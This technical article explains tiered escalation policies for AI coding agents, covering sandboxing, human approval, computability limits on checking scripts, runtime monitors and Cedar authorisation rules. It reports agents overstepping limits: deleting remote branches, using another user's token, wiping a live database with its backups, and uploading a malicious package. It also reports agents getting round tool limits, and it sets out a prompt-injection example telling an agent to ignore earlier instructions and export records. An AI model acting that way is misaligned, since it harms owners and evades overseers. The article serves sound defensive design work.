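# Tiered escalation policies for AI agents: proof, containment and human approval

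## What a tiered escalation policy is and what it has to decide

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. A tiered escalation policy is a rule that determines what happens to each action before it takes effect. Some actions run immediately, some run inside an environment that limits the damage, some wait for review, and some are blocked. Many of the documented policies are for coding agents, which often have as much access to a computer as the developer who starts them. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, the agent can run any command that its user could run in the terminal.

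### How an agent acts

The model acts on the machine only by producing text, part of which may be a request to use a tool. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before making its next request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a short session in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests two files, an edit and a second test run. This time all three tests pass, and the loop ends when the model writes a message with no request in it. Larger jobs can take dozens of requests.

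Each request is one action, and a policy applies between the request and its execution, while the harness can still change or stop the action. If the harness stops it, the session continues and the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The policy therefore has to cover the next attempt too, which may pursue the same goal in a less obvious way.

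Suppose a developer asks an agent to release a new version of a small web service. The agent reads a configuration file to learn how the service is set up, edits some source code and runs the project's tests. It then pushes a branch, which uploads its changes to the team's shared repository under a separate name. Finally, it migrates the live database, changing the structure of the tables that hold customers' data. The developer made one request, but the agent took five actions with different risks. A mistake in reading the configuration file would probably do no harm, while a mistake in the migration could destroy the business's records.

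### Why one rule for everything fails

Asking a person each time looks like the most cautious rule. Claude Code did roughly this by default when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared in March 2026, asking before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic writes that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. In the release example, the migration request would then look much like the harmless requests before it, and the person would approve it with as little attention.

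Claude Code also had a setting that turned off every prompt, which offered no protection. AWS's security guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* treats both extremes as errors, because reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamp approvals and reviewing nothing leaves the agent's autonomy unlimited.

A less obvious candidate is to run every action in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the action can reach. Nobody would then need to answer prompts. Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A more basic difficulty is that a release has to change something outside the sandbox. For example, a database migration eventually has to run on the live database, not only on a copy.

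### Four routes and two kinds of error

A tiered policy therefore keeps several routes open and picks one for each action.

- Run at once: the harness executes the action without review, because a standing allow rule covers it or a program has shown that it meets a written rule.
- Run in containment: the action executes, but its effects stay inside a boundary or someone can undo them.
- Ask: the action waits for a reviewer, either a person or a second AI model standing in for one.
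- Refuse: the action does not run. Where the refusal is a hard denial, no confidence score and no approval within the policy can override it.

Other schemes use different sets of outcomes. *AIRGuard* (2026), which describes a research system that controls agents' actions as they run, has seven: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine and block. *AgentTrust* (2026), a similar project, has allow, warn, block and review. Amazon's reliability guidance, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, has only autonomous, notify and approve. Much of the difference is in record-keeping, since "warn" and "notify" both let the action go ahead and tell somebody. It matters more if a scheme has no containment option, because every doubtful action must then go to a reviewer or be decided by guesswork.

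Containment does not authorise an action, so an agent that may not read the payroll may not read it in a sandbox either. In *AIRGuard*, an estimate of risk can make enforcement stricter, but it cannot make an unauthorised action allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a risk score may decide whether an otherwise permitted action needs an extra approval or more logging, but should not replace the firm rules about what an agent may never do.

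Whatever routes it uses, a policy can stop a harmless action (a false block) or let a harmful one through (a miss). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it stops, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Since the two rates have different denominators, neither means much alone. A policy that allows everything has a false-positive rate of zero, and one that refuses everything has a false-negative rate of zero.

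Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful, and the policy stops 2% of the harmless ones and misses 20% of the harmful ones. It will stop about 20 harmless actions and four harmful ones. Because most of the actions it stops are harmless, the developer will probably conclude that the policy is broken, even though it missed only one harmful action. Asking a person for approval or containing the action makes both errors less serious. A harmless action that waits for approval takes someone's attention instead of failing, and a harmful action in a sandbox does no damage outside it as long as the boundary holds.

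### How sure, and how bad if wrong

Choosing a route requires judging how certain it is that the action is harmless, and how bad the result would be if that judgement were wrong. *AgentTrust* defines the two separately. Its evaluator takes the session's history and a proposed action, and returns a verdict, an explanation, a risk level on a five-step scale from none to critical, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

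Merging certainty and potential harm into a single danger score loses the information needed to choose the route. The project's tests execute code that nobody has fully checked, so certainty is low, but an error inside a sandbox does little harm. The migration's commands might be short and clear, and a reviewer might be 99% sure that they are right, but that still leaves a one in a hundred chance of damaging the only copy of the customers' data. The two could easily receive the same middling score, even though the tests should run in a sandbox and the migration should go to a person for approval.

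The severity of an error depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so a user can undo the change. According to Anthropic's guide, these checkpoints cover only file changes, and there is no equivalent for actions on databases, outside services or deployments. A backup doesn't guarantee recovery if the agent can reach it too. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, his coding agent deleted a live database volume together with its backups.

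The policy also has to consider an action's reach, which is whether its effects stay in the agent's own workspace or extend to shared systems, other people's work or the public. Engineers often call this the blast radius. Reach and reversibility don't always go together. Deleting a developer's unsaved work is permanent but local, while a post on a public page is easy to delete but may already have been read. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when small models should hand work to larger ones, grades actions on both properties. It places an unsent draft email in a low tier and an email sent to an outside recipient in a higher one. The same tool can also change tier with its arguments, as when a narrow read becomes a bulk export, so a policy based only on the tool's name will get such cases wrong.

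Whether an action does damage depends partly on authorisation, because a deletion that serves an owner who asked for it is a loss to one who didn't. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, distinguish whether a credential permits a call from whether the user's current request justifies it, two questions that software tends to merge. An agent may hold a credential for exporting records because another job needs it. If the user has asked only for a summary of this period's records, an export falls outside the request even though the credential allows it. In their design, the request can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. They concede a weak point, which is that a person or system has to interpret the request and can read it too broadly while staying within the standing permissions.

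### Where dangerous actions come from

Anthropic's March 2026 account gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first item on the list is overeagerness, in which the agent correctly interprets the user's goal and works toward it, but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of such cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 went further in a case described in its system card (a safety report Anthropic published with the model). It found a GitHub token that it had identified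 as belonging to a different user, and used it. The PocketOS deletion also began with a token, which the agent had found in an unrelated file.

An agent can also do something that looks similar from outside by honest mistake, because it is wrong about the facts. Told to "cancel my job", an agent in Anthropic's log picked the job with the closest matching name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it without establishing whose it was. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, from July 2026, describes a more damaging case. A developer reported that an agent repairing the structure of a personal project's database gave the tool the live database's address where it expected a disposable test database. The tool dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), which gives the perspective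 of Prisma, the company that makes the tool, explains that older versions planned a migration by replaying past changes in the disposable database, which they wiped without a prompt at the start of every run.

The third cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. In Zhu and Wang's example, a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains a command to ignore earlier instructions and export all records. If the model obeys, its export request may be well formed and its credentials valid, but the user never authorized the export.

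The fourth cause is a misaligned model, which Anthropic describes as canonically pursuing a goal of its own. In March the company wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Its September 2026 assessment examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, the model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned, citing recklessness and a bias towards reading evidence as proof that the exercise was simulated, but it found no goals beyond the assigned task. These cases therefore fall somewhere between the first cause and the fourth, which look harder to separate than they did in March. Anthropic's *Investigating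 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder borderline cases, in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

As Anthropic points out, the harness should stop the action in all four cases. The cause still matters because it affects how far a policy can trust the agent's stated reasons. An overeager agent will give a sincere and plausible reason, a mistaken one will give a false reason in good faith, and one under an attacker's influence may give whatever reason the attacker supplied. In the September assessment, Anthropic found that monitors which read the model's reasoning would have missed the malicious-package incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. It is therefore better for a policy to judge the action and the user's own words than to rely on the agent's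 explanation.

### A release, action by action

The three measures of consequence, with a rough sense of how certain each action is, give the web-service release a first set of routes.

| Action | Way back | Reach | Cover in the request | Provisional route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the configuration file | Nothing to undo, unless a secret leaks | Project folder | Implied | Run at once |
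| Edit source code | Version control or a checkpoint | Project folder | Yes | Run at once |
| Run the project's tests | Unknown in advance | Whatever the code can reach | Implied | Run in containment |
| Push a branch | Partial, since others may have copied it | Shared repository | Implied | Run at once for the agent's own branch, otherwise ask |
| Migrate the live database | Only with a sound backup | Customers' data | Unclear | Ask |

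Reading changes nothing, and both Anthropic and Amazon let agents read by default. Reading a configuration file that holds passwords is still risky, because the agent can later send the passwords somewhere.

Published advice on edits differs. Amazon's security guidance calls for one reviewer even for low-risk writes, while Anthropic lets agents edit files inside the project without review because version control keeps the old text. Anthropic's approach seems right for source code that someone will inspect before release. An edit to a source file also has no effect until something runs the file.

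Running tests executes the project's code, so it needs more care than the word "test" suggests. Anthropic's guide gives the standard test command for JavaScript projects as an example of a trusted command that users might allow permanently. But that command runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent has just been editing the project, which may include those files. If the configuration points at the live database, a careless test could write to it. Running the tests in a sandbox that can't reach the database removes that danger, even if no one has read the code.

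A push cannot happen in a sandbox, because it sends code off the machine. Anthropic's defaults let an agent push to the branch it is working on but block pushes straight to the main branch, and the same rule works here. It would fail for a team whose systems automatically deploy every pushed branch, because each push is then a deployment that a person should see.

The migration goes to a person under every criterion. "Release the new version" may or may not include permission to alter the database, and only the developer knows which. A migration can be mild, such as adding an empty column, or severe, such as dropping a table. Madden describes a newer version of Prisma's tool that labels each operation so that a reviewer can tell them apart. Rehearsing the migration on a copy of the database would give the developer evidence for the decision, but it would not settle whether to run it on the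 real database or whether the address in the configuration file is correct.

None of the five actions should be refused outright. A hard denial would fit if the migration failed halfway and the agent proposed to reset the live database and start again, or if a check before deployment failed and the agent tried again with a flag that skips the check. Anthropic's log contains an example of the second case. After a denial, the agent would have to find another way or report that it was stuck.

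## What can and cannot be proved about an action before it runs

In the release example, the project's tests went to a sandbox because nobody could tell in advance what they would do. Computability theorists proved, decades before anyone built an agent, that no program can correctly report, for every script, whether it would break a given rule. With such a program, the harness could run the safe scripts at once and refuse the rest, and might not need the sandbox. Computability theory also shows which weaker guarantees are possible and what we must give up for each.

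### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Some questions about a program concern its text, such as whether it contains the word "delete" or is longer than 100 lines. Others concern its behaviour, such as whether it ever deletes a file. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can answer a question about behaviour correctly for every program. The only exceptions are trivial questions, which have the same answer for all programs.

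Rice's theorem generalises an older result about the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. Kalhauge's *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a Danish university course on program analysis, proves that no algorithm solves it. Suppose a function takes any program and correctly returns "true" if the program halts and "false" if it doesn't. We could then write a program that passes itself to this function and keeps looping for as long as the result is "true". That program would loop forever if the function returned "true" and stop if it returned "false", so the function would be wrong either way and cannot exist.

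The same impossibility carries over to checking scripts for safety. Let the rule be that a script must never delete the file customers.db. Take any program P and any input x, and write a script S with two steps:

1. Simulate P on input x, in an interpreter that has no access to files.
2. Delete customers.db.

The script reaches step 2 only if step 1 finishes. So S breaks the rule if P halts on x, and S is safe if P runs forever. Now suppose that a checker always finished and always classified scripts correctly. To find out whether P halts on x, one could write S, which is a mechanical job, and give it to the checker without ever running it. "Safe" would mean that P never halts and "unsafe" would mean that it does. The checker would have solved the halting problem, so there can be no such checker. (Step 1 has to be a simulation. If P ran directly, it might delete the file itself, and S could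 then be unsafe even though P never halts.)

The argument also holds if step 2 sends an email or drops a database table. It applies to any checking procedure a computer can carry out, including a language model that reads the script and gives a verdict. A better model will be right about more scripts, but no model can be right about all of them.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

In the 1980s, Fred Cohen reached a similar result about computer viruses, that no detector can be perfect. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. The proof also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984). It assumes a procedure D that correctly decides whether any program is a virus, then describes a program that calls D on itself. D is always wrong about this program, which infects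 other files if D returns "not a virus" and does nothing harmful if D returns "virus".

Script S is hard to judge because it contains a hard computation. Cohen's program instead defeats the detector by using the detector's own verdict, which is closer to what an attacker would do. An attacker doesn't need Cohen's full construction, because anyone who can run a checker can keep changing a program until it passes. In Cohen's example, a scanner recognises a virus by the number 1234567 in its first line, so the attacker changes the number to 123456.

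Cohen also points out that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. That is true if the virus's code is fixed, but a virus can rewrite itself as it spreads. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) reports that Chess and White later showed that some viruses have no error-free detector, even for someone who has taken the virus apart and fully understood it.

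Cohen then argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour is also undecidable, because a virus uses the same operating system services as legitimate programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, though nobody would want to block it. This argument is looser than the first one, because it depends on how one defines legitimate use. Still, anyone who writes a specification faces the problem that the same file write can be an infection or an ordinary software update. Cohen suggested settling for a test that a computer can carry out, and accepting that it would flag some harmless programs and miss some viruses. He added that an attacker who knows the test's threshold can stay below it.

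### Soundness, completeness and "unknown"

*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) defines a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and an assertion about it, always terminates, and returns either "true" or "don't know".

- The verifier is sound if the program really satisfies the assertion whenever the verifier returns "true".
- The verifier is complete if it returns "true" whenever the program satisfies the assertion.

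A version of Rice's theorem applies to verifiers. If the assertions are about what a program computes, a verifier can be both sound and complete only when every assertion is trivial, meaning it holds for all programs or for none.

A sound verifier never certifies an action that breaks the specification, and a complete one certifies every action that obeys it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. As Cousot and colleagues note, a verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound but useless. Even a useful sound verifier protects only against what the specification forbids. For example, a proof that a script never deletes customers.db does not show that the script won't email the file to a stranger.

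The words "sound" and "complete" can be confusing in descriptions of real tools because their meaning depends on what the tool is meant to find. Kalhauge explains that a sound analysis for rejecting buggy programs is the same as a complete analysis for finding bugs. Anyone choosing a checker should therefore ask which kind of mistake the checker rules out, whichever word the documentation uses.

Rice's theorem implies that a checker that always terminates must sometimes allow a script that breaks the rule, block one that obeys it, or return "unknown". Allowing the checker to run forever doesn't help in practice, because an agent can't wait forever for an answer, and a time limit turns the endless cases into "unknown".

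Every sound verifier for a rule like this one leaves infinitely many safe scripts uncertified, so engineers can't remove the unknowns one at a time either. If a sound verifier left only finitely many safe scripts uncertified, somebody could add those scripts to it as a list, and it would then be both sound and complete, which is impossible.

Engineers can make the verifier certify more of the scripts that matter. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives a simple example of such an approximation. No analysis can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually terminates, but one can decide whether a program terminates within 100 steps by simulating it for 100 steps on every input it could read in that time. Accepting only those programs is sound, though it rejects a program that needs 101 steps. Raising the limit to 1,000 steps accepts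 more programs but takes more computation, and it still rejects some programs that terminate.

Containment and review exist largely to handle these unknowns without guesswork. A verifier in a tiered policy can therefore be strict, because an action it fails to certify goes to a sandbox instead of being rejected outright.

Many existing tools are not sound. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in the field that Kalhauge quotes, states that virtually all published whole-program analyses are unsound for real programming languages, because they skip common features that are hard to handle conservatively. Such a tool may be very good at finding bugs. But if it reports no problems in a script, that is evidence, not proof, that the script has none, and a policy shouldn't treat the script as certified.

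### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must work for every program, so it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. A script that prints the date and stops is easy to prove harmless, and so are many longer ones. Møller and Schwartzbach conclude in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to involve approximation.

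One way around the theorem is to restrict what an agent can express. Cohen describes a system whose only function is to display a file. No sequence of requests to it can modify anything, so nobody needs to analyse the requests. He thought this might suit a fixed database or a mail system but certainly not a development environment, where people need to write and run programs. Coding agents have the same problem, since running code is a large part of their job.

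A harness can check some properties of a single structured call before it runs. When an agent asks to read a file through a dedicated tool, the request contains a tool name and a path. The harness can work out which file the path refers to and check whether it is inside the project folder. This check always finishes quickly, and its result is correct as long as the tool only reads. A request to push to a named branch can be checked in a similar way. Verifiers built for agents rely heavily on calls of this kind.

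A shell command can look just as simple but be much harder to check, because the shell is a programming language. For example, a clean-up command might delete everything in a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If an earlier step left the variable empty, exactly the same command text could delete from the top of the disk instead. The command that runs the project's tests is even shorter, but the program it starts can be any size.

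Another objection to the theorem is that it assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Bueno and colleagues take this objection seriously in their study of packers, which are tools that compress or encrypt a program so that it unpacks itself only when it runs. Malware authors use them to hide code from scanners. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program with unlimited memory will unpack itself, but an algorithm can decide this when memory has a fixed limit, because the program then has a finite number of possible configurations (the contents of its memory, its current position and the input it has left to read). The algorithm simulates the program and counts the steps. If the count exceeds the number of configurations, the program has repeated one and is in a loop, so it will never do anything it hasn't already done.

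This method is correct, but for a real computer it would take many orders of magnitude longer than the lifetime of the universe. A system with n bits of memory can be in 2^n states, so 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Limiting the running time helps more. Bueno and colleagues prove that deciding whether a program can unpack itself within a given number of steps is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, although good algorithms often solve the cases that come up in practice.

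Hardware designers have worked on problems like this for decades using model checking, which searches a system's states for one that breaks a rule. In the early 1980s, according to the same paper, model checkers could handle about 16 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. They reached about 66 by treating large sets of states as a unit, and by 2013 the best could handle around 5,000. Every extra bit doubles the number of states, so this was a huge advance. But 5,000 bits is still a tiny fraction of a laptop's memory, so a proof about ordinary software usually has to ignore most of the machine's state and focus on the part the rule concerns.

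### When code resists analysis

Script S and Cohen's virus are artificial, so they leave open whether the limits of analysis matter for real code. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) tested this with real malware in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*. They built a tool that rewrites a finished program to make it harder to analyse without changing its behaviour. The tool replaces fixed values with calculations that always produce those values, though an analyser can't easily tell that they do. In one version, working out the value exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem, so the difficulty doesn't depend on a weakness in one particular analyser.

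They applied the tool to three worms, all of which four commercial virus scanners had recognised. Afterwards, two of the scanners missed all three worms and the other two missed one each. Those two still relied partly on telltale bytes in the worms' stored data, which the tool had left alone. A more advanced detector, which used model checking to look for a pattern of behaviour rather than a pattern of bytes, had identified the original worms but missed all three rewritten ones.

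The rewriting's overhead was low enough to be practical. With the simpler calculations, programs grew by 237% on average, and programs that compute intensively took about 50% longer to run. Only 11 of 774 rewritten Linux programs crashed. Moser and colleagues point out that treating signs of rewriting as suspicious would cause false blocks, because companies use similar methods to protect their intellectual property. They conclude that defenders also need to observe programs as they run, because most of the disguises stop working once the code executes.

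The scanners in this experiment looked for signs of harm and let everything else through, so they missed harmful code that they couldn't analyse. A sound verifier would also have failed to analyse that code, but it would have returned "unknown" instead of approving the worm. This is a strong reason to require positive proof before an action skips the other tiers, and to treat a clean scan as weaker evidence than a proof.

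An agent has little reason to disguise its code unless an attacker is influencing it, so the experiment probably overstates how often a checker for agents would fail. But ordinary code can be unintentionally opaque, because scripts build commands from variables, download and run packages, and load settings from files that another step has just changed.

### Monitoring a run and rewriting a program

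If analysis can't settle what a script will do, the harness or the operating system can let it start and stop it when it is about to break the rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules this method can enforce. He considers monitors that follow a program's steps as they happen and terminate the program if the next step would violate the policy. Firewalls and the access controls of an operating system work in this way. He shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

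- Each run either obeys or breaks the policy by itself, regardless of what other runs might have done.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing it does later can repair that.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that some particular bad thing never happens.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where sending is allowed, and moves to "file read" at the first read. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. The same method applies to agents. Reading a password file may be acceptable, and so may making a network request, but a request made after the read could leak the passwords. A policy that judges each action separately would allow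 both, while a monitor that records the session can stop the request.

The message rule is stricter than its goal, which is to keep the file's contents from getting out. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't observe runs that didn't happen. Schneider concludes that no monitor can enforce a rule that blocks all leaks and nothing else. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents leaks but also blocks some harmless messages.

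Monitors also can't make a program take an action. In another of his examples, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else until the program delivers the service, but the program can still stop without delivering it.

Hamlen and colleagues compare three ways to enforce a policy: analyzing a program before it runs, rewriting it before it runs, and monitoring it as it runs. Analysis can enforce exactly those policies that an algorithm can decide. Monitoring can also enforce some policies that no algorithm can decide, as script S shows. The monitor lets the simulation of P run and blocks the deletion if P halts. If P never halts, the script never reaches the deletion, so the monitor can enforce the rule without working out whether P halts.

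A rewritten program must always obey the policy, and it must behave equivalently to the original if the original already obeyed it. Suppose a folder contains a file whose existence is secret, and the policy requires programs to behave as they would if the file weren't there. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the program so that every listing of the folder leaves the file out, without finding out whether the original would have reacted to the file.

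The table shows which methods can enforce four policies that Hamlen and colleagues discuss.

| Policy | Analysis before the run | Monitoring | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

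A monitor can detect any problem that analysis can, since it could run the analysis when the program loads. Analysis is still useful because it finds problems before the program runs, while a monitor may find one only after hours of work that somebody then has to roll back. Monitoring also slows the program down.

A monitor can detect a violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. A program declares that it has finished, the service lends the resource to a second program, and then the first program uses it again. The monitor detects the violation only then, when both programs already have the resource. Preventing this would require determining, at the time of the declaration, whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which is another instance of the halting problem.

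A monitor that can only stop a program can't enforce a policy that requires the program to do something before it ends, because stopping the program can itself violate the policy. For example, a database migration might remove an old table and then create its replacement. If the monitor stops the migration between those steps to prevent some other violation, the database is left with neither table, which may be worse than the violation.

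Schneider also assumes that the monitor can stop the program and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. A coding agent that can edit the file containing its own permissions violates the second assumption. A rule about sending messages also works only if its author has identified every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. For an agent with a shell, the ways could include web requests, email, a push to a repository and a package manager that reports usage to its maker.

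### Combining the methods

These results suggest how to combine checks. If two sound verifiers test an action against the same complete specification, a certificate from either is enough for the action to run. Adding another verifier reduces the number of unknowns, but it also adds risk, because a mistake in any one of them can let a harmful action through. Schneider shows that monitors running together enforce all of their policies, since any of them can stop the program. Adding a monitor therefore can't weaken the protection the others give, though it can add false blocks. A team can add monitors fairly freely as long as it tracks the interruptions, but it should be much more careful about what it accepts as proof.

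The rules a monitor can enforce also depend on where it runs. To the harness, "run the project's tests" is a single action that it can only allow or stop as a whole. The operating system handles the same test run as thousands of steps, such as opening a file or connecting to an address. If the tests must not contact the live database, the harness can enforce that rule only by refusing to run them, while the operating system or the network can enforce it fairly easily. This is why the harness can pass an unproved action to a sandbox and still rely on the rule being enforced.

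In the release example, an analyser can detect whether the text of the database migration contains a command to drop a table, and a monitor can stop that command, but neither can establish whether the developer wanted the table dropped. A person has no general solution to the halting problem either, and may well be worse than a program at tracing what a long script does. The reason to ask the developer is therefore that they know what the request meant.

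## Building the tier of actions that run on proof

An action belongs in this tier when a program can certify that it meets a written rule. Certified actions skip both the sandbox and the reviewer, so nothing later in the policy will catch a mistake. Builders can add checks gradually, starting with a list of trusted tool names and working up to machine-checked proofs, because any action the checks can't yet certify goes to another tier.

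### Tools that only read

The simplest certificate is a tool's name on a list of read-only tools. The harness looks up the name and runs the call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which draws on building one desktop harness and testing ten others, reports that these harnesses commonly start read-only calls while the model is still writing its reply, but hold writes until the reply ends. If someone mistakenly lists a tool that can write, it can change something before the harness has seen the whole reply.

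Whether a tool only reads depends on its code and configuration, so someone has to check both before listing it. Joshi gives the example of a tool for managing computer clusters. The tool's configuration can specify a program that runs even when the tool is only reading data.

An action that only reads data can still expose a password. Joshi recommends hiding the standard locations of login keys from every tool, including the harness's own file reader, which a sandbox around shell commands doesn't cover. The suggested test tries three spellings of a hidden path in every parameter of every registered tool that could hold a path. The harness should ask for approval or refuse every time. The test also catches a newly added tool whose path parameter has an unexpected name.

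### Reading shell commands exactly

A list of names doesn't work for the shell, because that one tool can run almost anything. The harness has to read the command itself, and Joshi recommends reading it in two ways, because a single parser can't handle both approvals and refusals well. The harness should approve a command only when it can determine exactly what the shell will do with it, and refuse anything that might be dangerous, even if that means misjudging some harmless commands.

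- If the strict reading accounts for every character and finds an approved form, the command runs.
- If the broad reading finds something prohibited, the harness refuses the command.
- Anything else asks a person, or goes to a sandbox first in a policy that has one.

The strict reader approves only syntax that fits a small grammar of permitted forms. A list of forbidden syntax would allow anything its author forgot to include. The grammar excludes commands nested inside other commands, program names held in variables and code passed to an interpreter.

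Even checking the status of a version-control repository needs care, because a planted repository can make the status command run a program that the repository specifies. Joshi treats the command as read-only under four conditions. First, no option may point it at another folder or configuration. Second, it may not share a line with a change of directory. Third, it may not first create the repository's internal files. Fourth, neither the current folder nor its parents may contain the files of a bare repository (one with no working copy) or a link to an unverified store.

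In one of Joshi's worked cases, a harness approved commands using a reader that its developers had written just for extracting a command's name. The reader and the shell used different rules for where a word ended, so the harness could approve one command while the shell ran another. Joshi's test for this inserts every control character and every space-like character at each word boundary of each approved form, and it fails if any variant moves from "ask" to "allow". Joshi's own harness does not yet satisfy the strict-reading rule, which suggests that the rule is much harder to implement than to state.

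### Exact checks and imperfect references

Some checks are conclusive when an action fails them but prove little when it passes. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studies three such checks on shell commands. They test whether the shell's parser accepts the syntax, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether each option appears in the program's help text or manual. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 tools, made up of 1,986 valid commands and four equal-sized groups of deliberately broken ones.

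The syntax and program checks stopped no valid commands. They are exact because a command that the shell can't parse will not run. The option check stopped 198 valid commands (10.0%), all of which used real options that the verifier had failed to extract from the documentation. The documentation is an imperfect reference, so an option missing from it may still be valid.

Together the three checks caught 95.8% of the broken commands. The two exact checks caught half, mainly because exactly half of the broken commands in the benchmark had bad syntax or a nonexistent program. Althoubi suggests letting the exact checks block a command and the option check only issue a warning. Ignoring the most ambiguous options, those with one dash and several letters, cut the false-positive rate to 7.0% without missing any more errors. But the benchmark contained no invalid options of that form, so it couldn't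 have shown any additional misses.

A command that deletes a user's home folder can pass all three checks because they test whether a command is valid, not whether it is harmless. Althoubi also assumes an agent that makes mistakes rather than an attacker. The checks are useful as a lightweight filter that gives the agent an error it can correct, but passing them shouldn't let an action skip the sandbox.

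The same study found that the format of a code edit affects whether the harness can check it. When an edit specified line numbers and the file had shifted by one line, the edit corrupted the file 99.1% of the time without raising an error. Edits that quoted the text they replaced were never applied in the wrong place when the harness required exact matches and refused ambiguous ones. A policy that runs source edits immediately, as in the release example, should therefore require the quoting format.

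### Authorisation rules in Cedar

Lists and command readers certify the kind of action an agent proposes, but many rules also depend on who is asking and on the values in the call. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, expresses such rules in a form that people can read and programs can analyse. AWS uses it in AgentCore Policy, which became generally available in March 2026. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its remote tools that blocks every call by default. A "permit" rule can allow a call, and a "forbid" rule overrides any permit. The check happens outside the model, so text that misleads the model can't change the rules.

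One of AWS's examples lets an online shop's agent apply a bulk discount when a Platinum customer orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from a signed identity token that the model can't alter, while the model itself supplies the quantity in its tool call. Cedar can guarantee that the quantity in the call is at least 50, but not that the customer asked for that many.

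Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, so evaluation always finishes and a program can translate the rules into mathematical formulas. AWS's analyser uses these formulas to find errors before anyone deploys the rules. It can detect a rule that requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, and so never allows anything, or one that covers orders of "at least 100 or under 100", and so allows everything. It can also compare two versions of a policy. For example, an editor might change a discount rule that excludes limited-edition products so that it excludes only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked.

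The analyser can't determine whether a refund limit of $500 should have been $50. It also can't help with rules about sequences, because plain Cedar evaluates each request separately. AWS released an extension called Dogwood in August 2026 to cover such rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that allows a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and number of shares within the past hour.

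Rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of an agent that makes three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed when each is checked. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, and it then denies the third. Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on conditions about earlier actions, so a team that needs them has to rely more on testing.

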